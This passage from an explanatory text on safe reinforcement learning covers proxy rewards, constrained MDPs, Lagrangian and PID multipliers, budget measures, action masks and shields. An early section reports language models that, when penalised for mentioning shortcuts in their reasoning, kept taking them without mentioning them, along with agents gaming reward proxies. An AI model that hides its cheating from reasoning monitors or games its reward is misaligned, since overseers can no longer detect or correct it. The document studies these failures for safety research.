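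Exceptions to a rule can open the same kind of gap. On nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues did not penalise collisions while their car was stationary, because some replayed vehicles would hit it whatever it did. This exception is reasonable, but it also means that the car can pull out in front of another vehicle, stop and be hit without penalty. They don't report that their agent learned to do this, but a developer who makes such an exception should check for it.

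Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Violations can disappear from this reasoning while the model still commits them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

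The penalty would have looked successful to anyone who read only the written reasoning. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had already found a similar effect in a deliberate experiment, described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. They too advise against strong training pressure on written reasoning.

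The same precaution makes sense for a car or a dosing agent. If a penalty depends on one measurement, the developer should judge compliance by another not used in training. For example, if the penalty uses the car's own estimate of its distance to other vehicles, the test should use the simulator's true positions. Otherwise the test could miss an agent that reduces its penalties by driving where its sensors underestimate the danger.

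### More capable agents and imperfect rewards

In all these cases the reward was a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people actually wanted. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied the effects of faulty proxies as agents become more capable. They gave agents slightly wrong rewards in several simulators, including ones for motorway traffic and blood glucose control in patients with diabetes. They varied the size of the agent's network, its training time, and the precision of its actions and observations.

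In one traffic task, the goal was a short average commute, but agents were rewarded for a high average speed. Agents with small networks let the cars they controlled merge onto the motorway. Agents with larger networks held those cars on the slip road so that traffic already on the motorway could keep moving fast. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because people were stuck on the slip road.

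More capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. In some tasks the change came suddenly at a certain level of ability, so a small agent's good behaviour did not predict how a larger one would behave. Developers who scale up training also have to watch for a different failure, such as the collapse of Roach's reward at a larger batch size, where the agent did badly even by its own reward.

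Later work explains why better proxies alone are unlikely to solve the problem. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no policy change that raises the proxy return lowers the true return. They prove that, apart from trivial cases, no proxy is unhackable when the agent can choose any policy, including those that choose actions at random. A proxy can be unhackable over a smaller set of policies, which is an argument for restricting what the agent can do as well as improving the reward.

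Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested one such restriction by penalising the agent for moving too far from a reference policy that behaved acceptably. They did this because a proxy usually tracks the true goal well enough during ordinary behaviour but fails when the agent does something unusual, such as blocking a slip road. Developers of language models commonly measure the distance between policies by comparing the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compared how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there, because a small change in one action can lead to a very different outcome. Their version prevented reward gaming better in four settings, including traffic and glucose control.

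This approach cannot guarantee a hard constraint if the reference policy sometimes breaks it. An agent that stays close to a policy that sometimes gives the forbidden dose can give that dose too.

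## Training with budgets: constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP replaces the penalty that a developer would have to guess with a budget for violations. If J_R is the expected return, J_C the expected total cost of an episode and d the budget, the problem is to

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d.

The dosing agent again has a budget of 0.1 forbidden doses per patient.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

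Most training methods combine the return and the cost into a single score, the Lagrangian:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d).

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which can't be negative. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes L, while a separate update adjusts λ to minimize it. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) explain in *Sauté RL* why this enforces the budget. If a policy is over budget, a larger λ can lower its score without limit, so it cannot be the best. If a policy is within budget, its lowest score is just its return, because the λ term is zero when λ = 0 or when the policy uses exactly its budget.

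Training alternates between the two updates. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the program measures the average cost and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a step size. The agent then improves its policy on the reward minus λ times the cost, and the next round begins.

In a simple example with η = 1, each patient could receive the forbidden dose at only one decision. The dose would add 0.5 to the return for nine in ten patients and 1.8 for the rest, who are sicker. The agent adjusts only partly in each round, as real agents do.

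| Round | λ in use | Forbidden doses per patient | Excess over 0.1 | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 1.85 |

If the fifth round has no violations, λ drops to 1.75. The forbidden dose is then worthwhile again, but only for the sicker patients, so the average settles at 0.1 and λ stops changing, without anyone having to know the gains of 0.5 and 1.8 in advance.

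Tessler and colleagues call their version of this method RCPO. They prove that it ends at a policy within budget if λ changes more slowly than the policy and training can't get stuck at an over-budget policy that no small change would improve. In their torque experiments, RCPO was the only method that brought the humanoid robot below the 25% limit. For the running robot HalfCheetah, a fixed weight of 0.00001 left torque at 40.8%, while a weight of 0.1 cut it to 13.9% but reduced the reward to −0.4, from 2,990 without a penalty. RCPO struck a much better compromise between torque and reward, at 26.7% and 1,547, but was still over the limit. It also exceeded the limit on two of the other five robots, by smaller amounts. The three fixed weights they tested were at least a thousand times apart, so a better one may lie between them.

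### Why the multiplier overshoots

In the worked example, any multiplier between 0.5 and 1.8 would have met the budget, but λ rose to 1.9. The update adds up all past excess, so λ keeps rising while the cost is above the budget, even if the cost is falling quickly. It peaks just as the cost reaches the budget, when it should be falling. The agent then becomes too cautious, λ slowly falls, and violations return.

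Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. A controller that reacts only to accumulated error tends to swing back and forth around its target. The usual remedy is a PID controller, which adds a *proportional* term for the current error and a *derivative* term for its rate of change to the *integral* term. Their multiplier is

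λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂),

where Δ is the current excess, I is the accumulated excess (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The three K values set the strength of each term. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary method.

With K_P = K_I = 1 and K_D = 0, the four readings in the table would give multipliers of 1.8, 2.1, 2.3 and 1.8. The multiplier starts higher, and when the violations stop it drops by 0.5 in one round rather than 0.05. The derivative term can raise λ before the budget is exceeded, for example if the average number of forbidden doses per patient rose from 0.02 to 0.08, still below the budget of 0.1.

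The researchers tested this on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. Robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur a cost for touching hazards, which are placed at random in each episode. The ordinary method oscillated or overshot in most of these tasks. For a four-legged robot with 12 joints, adding the proportional term stopped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested, with good rewards. A larger step size also stopped them, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

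The other main family of methods is designed to keep the agent within budget at every update. The best known is constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. CPO uses data from the current policy to estimate how a small change would affect both the return and the cost. It considers only changes small enough for these estimates to be trustworthy, and picks the one with the highest predicted return whose predicted cost stays within d. If the estimates were exact, the agent would stay near or within its budget throughout training. In practice they contain errors, and each update takes more computation than a Lagrangian step. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed CPO in the 2019 Safety Gym comparison.

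### A weight sets a trade, a budget states a level

A Lagrangian method still trains the agent with a penalty, but Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that the budget matters even after somebody has found a good penalty. Their argument concerns non-negotiable requirements in machine learning generally.

Their main argument is that budgets improve accountability. A budget sets a limit that anyone can test the finished system against. A penalty weight only sets how much task performance outweighs a violation, and the number of violations is a by-product. Lowering the weight also relaxes the safety requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning, whereas relaxing a budget changes the requirement visibly.

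The dosing example shows how easily this could happen. With a fixed penalty of 1.9, no patient gets the forbidden dose. If a developer lowers the penalty to 1.7 to improve blood pressure control, one patient in ten gets it, but the change appears in the log only as a slightly different training setting. Moving the budget from 0 to 0.1 would have the same effect, but the pharmacist would probably want to discuss that change.

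This argument doesn't strictly require constrained training. A hospital could state a level, let developers train with any penalty, and test the finished agent against that level. But developers would then have to search for a penalty weight that produces a passing agent, and Ramirez and colleagues give two reasons why that search can be slow or even hopeless.

One problem is that a suitable penalty weight may not exist. Suppose the goal is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin(x) ≤ ε, where ε is a limit between 0 and 1. Cosine falls and sine rises as x grows, so the best choice is the largest x allowed, arcsin(ε). With a fixed weight c, the problem becomes minimising cos(x) + c·sin(x). This curve is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end. If c is below 1, the answer is π/2, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the answer is 0, which satisfies the limit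 but gives the largest possible cosine. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives arcsin(ε).

A Lagrangian method found the right answer at each level tested, but only when a proportional term strongly damped the updates. The ordinary update either oscillated or stopped at one end.

The other reason is that a suitable weight may be hard to find. They trained a simple classifier on 400 points, half in each class, and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, as fixed weights and as step sizes for λ. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the average to within one percentage point of 70%, with 84% accuracy. None of the fixed weights came that close. A weight of 1 gave an average of 54%, and the next weight up, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of only 74%.

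The grid was coarse, and the researchers acknowledge that a finer one might well contain a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. In the successful runs λ ended at about 1.83, so it would be sensible to start searching around there. The test therefore shows that a step size needs less precise tuning than a weight, because it affects how training reaches the target but not the target itself. In another of their tests, a developer needed seven training runs to find a weight that would halve the size of a small neural network.

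On the classifier, constrained training took 5.2% longer per run than training with a fixed penalty. The difference was 0.28 seconds, about as large as the variation between runs. On the neural network, constrained training took 1.6% longer.

The paper also considers objections to its position. A penalty suits a preference with no clear threshold, such as a smooth ride, better than a constraint does. Fixed penalties fit existing training software, and moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. Constrained problems can be hard to solve, especially when the program must estimate the cost from small samples, and damping adds settings of its own. Finally, a system that meets its limit on the training data may not meet it on new data. The paper's reply is that penalties have the last problem too, and that difficulty in solving the right problem doesn't justify solving a different one. That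 is reasonable for a hard constraint, but it doesn't help a developer whose constrained training fails to settle.

None of these tests involved reinforcement learning, where the agent's own behaviour changes the data it learns from. The cosine example also transfers less well to constrained MDPs, because an agent can choose at random between two policies and so achieve any average of their results. This removes the arch-shaped trade-offs, at least if the agent can represent every policy, and leaves only ties like the one in the example of the delivery robot and its short cut past the school.

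### What an average lets through

Random choice makes a fixed weight work only because the limit applies to the average. Suppose the limit on the sine is ε = 0.6 in the cosine example. A single choice of x can bring the cosine down to 0.8. Picking π/2 on 60% of tries and 0 on the rest gives an average sine of 0.6, exactly on the limit, and an average cosine of 0.4. This halves the cosine but breaks the limit on 60% of tries.

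An agent with an average budget has the same incentive. In the dosing example, the average of 0.1 comes entirely from the sicker patients, each of whom receives the forbidden dose. A fixed penalty of 1 also failed for these patients. The budget limits how many patients receive the forbidden dose, but it doesn't protect any particular patient.

Sootla and colleagues observed this pattern in a simulated double pendulum where doing the task well conflicts with staying safe. Agents trained with CPO or a Lagrangian method met the budget on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. In some episodes they behaved much like an unconstrained agent.

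Experts who want to limit bad episodes can choose from several other quantities. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) treats four kinds of limit together: on the expected cost, the chance of exceeding a threshold, the expected excess above it, and the worst case. Another common choice is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. Suppose the budget is 25 and, out of 100 episodes, 90 have a cost of 10, five have a cost of 60 and five have a cost of 100.

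| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Average cost | 17 |
| Chance of exceeding 25 | 10% |
| Average excess above 25 | 5.5 |
| Average of the worst 10% (CVaR) | 80 |
| Worst case | 100 |

This agent satisfies an ordinary constrained MDP with a budget of 25. An expert who would accept a few small overruns but no large ones should limit the excess or the CVaR, because under a limit on the chance of exceeding 25, a cost of 26 counts the same as a cost of 100.

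### Keeping track of the budget during an episode

An agent can stay within budget in each episode only if it knows how much of the budget it has already used. As with the paracetamol limit, the solution is to put this information in the state. Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget, which starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. (With discounting it also needs rescaling, but they left the safety cost undiscounted in their experiments.) Once the remaining budget drops below zero, the agent loses a fixed amount n at every step instead of receiving its ordinary reward.

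If n were infinite, the best policy would never overspend, provided that some policy can avoid it. In practice n is finite, so this is again a reward penalty, though one that uses more information. As with other penalties, n can be too small or too large. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced bad episodes, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 brought some back, probably for numerical reasons.

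Both parts of the method matter. Without the larger penalty, the agent behaved as if it had no constraint. When the agent's state left out the remaining budget, it was safe on the double pendulum but did the task badly and left much of its budget unused, because it could not adjust its behavior to the amount left. An agent trained with randomly chosen budgets could also work with a new budget without retraining, which would help a hospital that wants to tighten a limit later.

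Jiang and colleagues use a similar design and calculate how large the penalty must be to limit the *chance* of overspending. Suppose the best unrestricted policy has a return of 90, and the best policy that never overspends has a return of 70. Overspending can then gain the agent at most 20 points on average. If the agent loses at least 400 points in each episode where it overspends, it can't benefit from overspending in more than 5% of episodes, because 5% of 400 is 20. The minimum penalty is the gain divided by the probability, as for the indifference point. This method also has the same weakness, because the developer must know the best safe return before training. The researchers acknowledge that their penalty may need tuning for each environment.

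*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) combines a Lagrange multiplier with a record of the cost so far. Its agent, UCP, limits the expected *excess* above the budget instead of the expected cost, so low-cost episodes can't make up for high-cost ones. UCP also trains on randomly chosen budgets. The paper compares several versions in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The results below are for a simulated car that has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a budget of 25.

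| Agent | Return | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lagrangian | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% | 48 |
| UCP | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% | 31 |
| UCP trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33 |

The ordinary agent stays well within budget on average but exceeds it in more than a quarter of episodes, usually by a lot. UCP exceeds the budget a third as often and by much less, but its return is about 9% lower. Training for a single budget nearly eliminates the overruns but lowers the return further.

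UCP limits the size of overruns better than their number. On Ant, a four-legged robot with a speed limit, it exceeded the budget in 39.5% of episodes, more often than the ordinary agent (25.7%). But the average cost of those episodes was 27.6, compared with 42.3 for the ordinary agent's overruns. If the budget marks a real danger threshold, the developer should set the agent's budget somewhat lower.

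### Benchmark results and how far to trust them

The newest methods are also designed to return the agent to the budget faster after a violation. CSPO, which Belouadah and colleagues published in 2026, adds a term to the multiplier while the agent is over budget, based on the size of the excess and how steeply the cost responds to changes in the policy. A correction large enough to work when the cost barely responds would push the cost far below the budget when it responds sharply. The term disappears once the agent is within budget, so it doesn't change which policies are solutions.

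They tested CSPO on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. In the four navigation tasks, a wheeled robot or a simple "point" robot has to reach goals or press buttons. Each cell gives the return, then the cost.

| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | PointButton | CarButton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 23.8 / 23.7 | 27.1 / 24.0 | 10.2 / 24.4 | 0.7 / 23.4 |
| Lagrangian | 21.8 / 22.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 0.5 / 25.8 |
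| PID Lagrangian | 6.4 / 25.1 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 1.4 / 24.0 | −1.4 / 32.7 |
| CPO | 22.6 / 26.9 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 7.0 / 25.0 | 0.9 / 33.3 |
| IPO (penalty) | 23.4 / 27.5 | 27.4 / 27.1 | 7.9 / 28.6 | 1.1 / 34.7 |
| EPO (penalty) | 20.2 / 24.6 | 25.1 / 25.2 | 6.4 / 24.3 | 0.1 / 24.2 |

CSPO stayed within the cost limit on all nine tasks. IPO, whose penalty grows as the cost approaches the limit, exceeded it on eight. EPO, which uses a separate network to set its penalty, exceeded it on only one, by 0.2, but earned less reward than CSPO on eight tasks. On HalfCheetah, CSPO earned 2,008, while another method within the limit earned 2,871.

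Both penalty methods are given the limit and adapt to it, so these results are weak evidence of how a fixed penalty for each violation would compare. The torque experiments with RCPO come closer to that comparison.

Rankings also depend heavily on who runs the tests. Belouadah and colleagues report that the ordinary Lagrangian method, built on the learning algorithm PPO, earns a return of 27.7 on CarGoal. Moghimi and Ávila Pires report 14.8 for the same combination on what appears to be the same task. PID control, which set the record in 2020, nearly fails at navigation in the table above but does much better in the other paper, where it runs on different learning algorithms. Similarly, UCP earned more than every rival method on all 16 navigation tasks, but much of that lead comes from a better underlying learner. On the car task, the rivals earned at most 22.3, while the UCP researchers'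 own ordinary Lagrangian agent earned 36.7.

In theory, the method from *Sauté RL* never exceeds the limit, but in six of those 16 tasks it exceeded the limit of 25 even *on average*. The theoretical guarantee assumes an infinite penalty and perfect training, so it is weak evidence that a particular trained agent will stay within the limit.

### Violations during training and after it

The multiplier usually starts at zero and rises only when the agent exceeds its budget, so the agent has to break the rule before training discourages it. In the worked example, the four rounds add up to 2.25 forbidden doses per patient. With 1,000 patients in each round, that is 2,250 forbidden doses, when the budget would have allowed 400. This would be unacceptable on a ward, though it does no harm in a simulator. Sootla and colleagues say their method doesn't solve this problem either.

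Reported violation rates can leave out the part of training with the most violations. Belouadah and colleagues measure violation frequency only after the first 30% of training. This is a fair way to compare how steadily agents behave once they have learned the basics, but someone who plans to train a physical robot needs the total number of violations from the first step.

An agent that met its budget in training may also exceed it later, because nothing enforces the budget once the policy is fixed. The dosing agent gives the forbidden dose to the sickest tenth of patients. In a hospital where a fifth of patients are that sick, the same policy would give 0.2 forbidden doses per patient, twice the budget. An agent that keeps adjusting its weights while it works, like the patrol robot described earlier, could correct this, but only after exceeding the budget for a while.

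### When the budget is zero

An expert who says "never" is asking for a budget of d = 0. In theory, this rules out violations, but it also makes the Lagrangian method hardest to run. The cost can't be negative, so the excess J_C − d can't be either, and the multiplier λ can never decrease. An agent exploring at random will occasionally break the rule, and each violation raises λ permanently. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that keeps growing often means that no policy can meet the constraint. With a budget of zero, it may only mean that the agent is still exploring.

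A limit of zero also causes trouble for the theory. The analysis of CSPO assumes that some policy stays below the limit by some margin, but no policy can have a cost below zero. Moghimi and Ávila Pires face the same problem with UCP, because its target is an expected excess of zero, whatever the budget. They therefore allow a small tolerance, so that λ can fall when the agent behaves well. This makes training easier, but it also turns a strict ban into one that allows rare violations.

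UCP's results with a budget of zero depend on what the rule covers. A robot has fairly direct control over its own speed, and in three of the six tasks with a speed limit, UCP's average cost was 0.0 to one decimal place, and it lost less than a tenth of the return it earned with a budget of 25. In the navigation tasks, where the rule is about what the robot runs into, the average cost was still between 0.1 and 3.4. The return barely fell in some of these tasks, but in others the robot lost most of it. On one button-pressing task, the return fell from 13.4 to 1.4, and the average cost was still 2.4.

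For the dose limit, all this effort would be unnecessary, because an action mask would enforce it from the first patient.

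## Blocking forbidden actions: masks and shields

A mask works at the last step of the agent's decision. Many agents score every action and convert the scores into probabilities, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. The mask sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the others until they add up to 1 again. If four actions have a probability of 25% each and the third is forbidden, the probabilities become about 33%, 33%, 0% and 33%. In practice, the program replaces the forbidden action's score with a large negative number, such as minus 100 million, before converting the scores.

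### What a mask does to training

Suppose the agent picks the first of these four actions and gets a return of 1. Without a mask, training raises that action's score and lowers the other three, in the proportions 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. With the mask, the proportions are 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the forbidden action's score does not change.

The example comes from *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020), which proves that the masked update is still a correct gradient for the masked policy, so the usual theory of training applies. But the program has to use the masked probabilities both to choose actions and to compute the update. When Huang and Ontañón masked only the choice, the policy changed much more abruptly between updates. On their largest map, the agent needed 49% of the training time to master the task, compared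 with 18% when the program masked both.

The task came from a simple strategy game in which a worker collects resources. At each step, the agent selects a square on the map. Usually only two squares hold a unit it can command, so on a map of 24 by 24 squares, a random selection is valid one time in 288. The game ignores invalid selections. Huang and Ontañón compared a mask with four penalties for invalid actions, ranging from 0 to 1 point. They counted a return of 40 as solving the task.

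| Map | Return with the best penalty | Return with a mask | Return after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 |

On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 worked as well as the mask, while a penalty of 1 reduced the return to zero. On the larger maps, most of the penalised agents learned to avoid invalid squares but collected almost nothing. They failed in much the same way as the cars that avoided collisions by staying parked.

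*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason why agents without a mask do badly. Suppose an agent is walking along a corridor towards a staircase, the only place where the action "descend" works. Descending achieves nothing on the squares before the staircase, so training lowers the action's score there. Because a neural network tends to give similar squares similar scores, the score also falls on the staircase, which the agent has not reached yet. In Craftax, a game with 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames.

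A safety penalty could do the same to a manoeuvre that is nearly always forbidden but occasionally essential, such as crossing a double line to avoid an obstacle. A mask prevents this because it doesn't change the action's score where the action is forbidden. The damage isn't always permanent, though. By the end of training in Craftax, the best agents without a mask had a return of 43.9, not far below the 45.6 of agents with one.

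In both studies the blocked actions were useless, so masking them did not reduce the reward. But a forbidden dose may sometimes bring a patient's blood pressure back into range, so a masked dosing agent can earn less reward than one that breaks the rule, as the expert intended.

### What happens when the mask comes off

The last column of the table shows how Huang and Ontañón's agents performed without a mask after training with one. On the 16 × 16 map, the agent selected an invalid square on about 165 of at most 200 steps. It still collected some resources, because the game ignored the invalid selections and let it try again. Huang and Ontañón reasonably count this as useful behaviour in a game, but in a hospital each invalid selection could be a forbidden dose.

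The Craftax agents did far worse, with their return falling from 45.6 to −0.9. Even in a simple corridor task that masked agents had solved almost perfectly, removing the mask cut the return from about 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.3. Zabounidis and colleagues explain that a masked agent can never choose an action where it is forbidden, so it gets no feedback that would teach it where the action is allowed.

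They solve this by also training the network to predict the mask. Using its predictions instead of the real mask, the agent had a return of 43.2. The predictions were about 99% accurate, which is good enough for a game but not for a hard constraint. If the dosing agent made independent errors in 1% of its decisions, about one patient in six would be affected, as in the earlier "99% safe" example. A dosing agent doesn't need such a predictor, because the real list of permitted doses is always available.

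### Checking what an action leads to

For a rule such as "never hit the vehicle ahead", the program has to check where each action leads. Krasowski and colleagues describe this check as a *safety function*, φ(s, a). It equals 1 if every state that could follow action a in state s

- breaks no rule, and
- still has at least one action that the function passes.

Otherwise it equals 0. The second condition keeps the agent out of irrecoverable states.

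A short induction proves that this works. Suppose the agent starts in a state with at least one action that passes, and takes one. The next state breaks no rule and also has an action that passes. The same holds at every later step, so an agent that takes only actions that pass always has one available and never breaks a rule.

This argument holds only if the model includes every state that could actually follow, the sensors report the current state to within a known error, and the program finishes the check before the agent has to act. The function may reject some safe actions, but it must never allow an unsafe one.

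The definition refers to itself, so it doesn't directly give a way to compute φ. When there are few states, a program can start with all the states that break no rule and delete any state where every action might lead outside the set. Each deletion can make other states unsafe, so the program repeats this until nothing more needs deleting. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move that the model allows. For their hot-water tank, the game had 602 states, and they computed the shield in less than a second.

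Larger problems quickly require too much computation. According to Krasowski and colleagues, one exact method for systems with continuous quantities, such as speed and position, is impractical with more than four such quantities. An approach that needs less computation is to check that after each action the agent could still follow a fallback plan that ends somewhere permanently safe. For a car, the fallback is usually to brake to a stop.

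Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it by 6 m/s². To stop, it needs

15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres.

A parked lorry is 40 metres ahead, and every half second the agent chooses between keeping its speed and braking. If it keeps its speed now, it will be 32.5 metres from the lorry at the next decision, which is enough room to stop, so the shield allows the action. Half a second later, keeping its speed would leave only 25 metres, which is too short to stop in, so the shield rejects the action and brakes instead. The car stops 6.25 metres short of the lorry.

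Without the shield, the car could have driven on until it was 25 metres from the lorry. That state is irrecoverable because the car would have hit the lorry at about 3.9 m/s even under full braking.

### Choosing a substitute action

When the agent's action fails the check, the shield has to supply another. Suppose the agent chooses to accelerate at 1 m/s², but only braking at between 2 and 6 m/s² is safe. The shield can *replace* this action with a fail-safe action, here braking at 6 m/s², or with a random action from the safe range. Alternatively, it can *project* the action onto the nearest safe one, braking at 2 m/s². Projection finds the action ã that minimises the distance to the agent's action a, subject to φ(s, ã) = 1.

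Alshiekh and colleagues suggested another kind of substitute action in a 2018 conference paper, which built on a 2015 proposal for shielding running systems. The agent ranks several actions by preference, and the shield carries out the first safe one. In a small maze with a moving opponent, only agents that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones found the best route. In a simulation of a car driving round a block, the shielded car learned faster and never hit a wall, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

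Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks: keeping a pendulum upright, and keeping a quadrotor (a small four-rotor drone) hovering in place despite random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms and ran each configuration ten times with different random seeds. All the agents with a safety check stayed safe throughout training, whereas agents without one were still breaking the rules after their performance had levelled off.

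On the quadrotor, the harder task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average and needed fewer interventions than projection. Projection puts the action at the edge of the safe range, which often leaves only a small safe range at the next step, so a few unsafe requests in a row can shrink it to almost nothing. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection without a solution, so the program needed a fallback.

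Masking is simple when the list of actions is short, but a steering angle can take any value. Krasowski and colleagues therefore rescaled the full range onto the safe one. If the wheels can turn up to 30 degrees either way but only turns of up to 10 degrees are safe, a request for 15 degrees becomes 5. Their method requires the safe range to be a box with the same centre as the full range, so it can't handle the braking example above. This requirement may also be part of the reason masking did worse on the quadrotor.

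The developer also has to decide what the agent should learn from an intervention. If the agent chose to accelerate but the car braked instead, training can credit the resulting reward to braking, to accelerating, or to accelerating with a penalty subtracted for the unsafe choice. The penalty worked best for both replacement and projection, giving the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Agents trained this way also earned more than the average unprotected agent. Crediting the action carried out helped with projection but hurt with replacement. The researchers suggest that a replacement often differs more from anything the agent would have done, which is a problem for algorithms that learn only from their own current policy.

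These tasks favoured shields. The agent earned the most reward in the middle of the safe region, so safety and performance seldom conflicted, and the disturbances never exceeded the limits built into the model. The perfect safety record therefore confirms that the researchers implemented the method correctly, but it is weak evidence of how a real drone would behave in a gust that exceeds those limits.

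### Why projection can stop an agent learning

Suppose again that only braking at 2 m/s² or harder is safe, and the best choice is to brake at 3. Projection turns a request to accelerate at 1, hold speed or brake at 1 into braking at 2. All three requests earn the same reward, so the agent cannot learn that braking at 1 was closer to the best choice than accelerating. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

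In general, unsafe actions along a line perpendicular to the edge of the safe range all map to the same safe action, so the gradient along that line is zero. If the agent also controls the steering, it can still learn to steer better, but training doesn't teach it to brake harder.

A developer can treat the projection as part of the environment, so the agent learns its effects from experience, or build it into the policy and calculate the gradient through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way. In practice, aliasing does more harm when the projection is part of the policy, because the calculated gradient is then exactly zero. When the projection is part of the environment, the agent only estimates the value of each action, and errors in those estimates can happen to push it in a useful direction.

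They compared the two approaches on four simulated tasks with TD3, an algorithm whose policy always picks the same action in the same state. Treating the projection as part of the environment worked clearly better for balancing a quadrotor, managing a building's energy use and navigating around obstacles. Building it into the policy was slightly better only on the pendulum. With A2C, an algorithm that chooses actions partly at random, the two approaches are mathematically identical.

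The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as

w × (requested action − safe action)².

With w = 0.5, the penalty is 4.5 points for choosing to accelerate at 1 m/s² but only 0.5 for choosing to brake at 1 m/s², so the agent can learn to brake harder. The penalty doesn't have to be large enough to enforce the rule, because the shield already enforces it.

However, heavier penalties sometimes made performance much worse on the pendulum. In the navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to the obstacles, all the remedies slightly lowered the A2C agents' return. With TD3, building the projection into the policy and adding the right remedy matched or beat the simpler approach on every task, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

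### What caution costs

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with a perfect shield can perform as well in the long run as the best policy that never breaks the rule. A perfect shield steps in only when an action could take the agent into a state from which it can no longer be sure of staying safe. Engineers often assume instead that any shield must make the agent perform worse.

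In the proof, a perfect shield leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. The agent can therefore still follow any safe policy but no unsafe one, so the best policy with the shield on earns exactly as much as the best safe policy. An algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary environment will also find it in the shielded one, provided the shield stays on after training.

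They tested the idea on a simulated robot car with two tasks: reaching a goal among pillars and driving fast around a circle between walls. One shield simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop safely. It had no violations in any of its five training runs on either task. Another shield used a neural network to estimate whether the car was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with constrained policy optimization or with an ordinary agent whose episodes ended at a violation. With either shield, the car earned at least as much reward as those agents, and on the circle task it earned the most with the simulating shield.

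A real shield usually has to be more cautious than a perfect one. If a car can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 35.6 metres to stop instead of 26.25. A shield that can't detect whether the road is wet must require the longer distance even on dry days. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overcautious check can leave the agent with only trivial options, such as staying parked at the roadside forever. If a trained car never moves, the cause may therefore be the shield rather than the reward.

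A shield also lowers reward if the rule itself is wrong. If the pharmacist's limit is too low for some patients, even a perfect shield will enforce it on them.

### When the model is wrong

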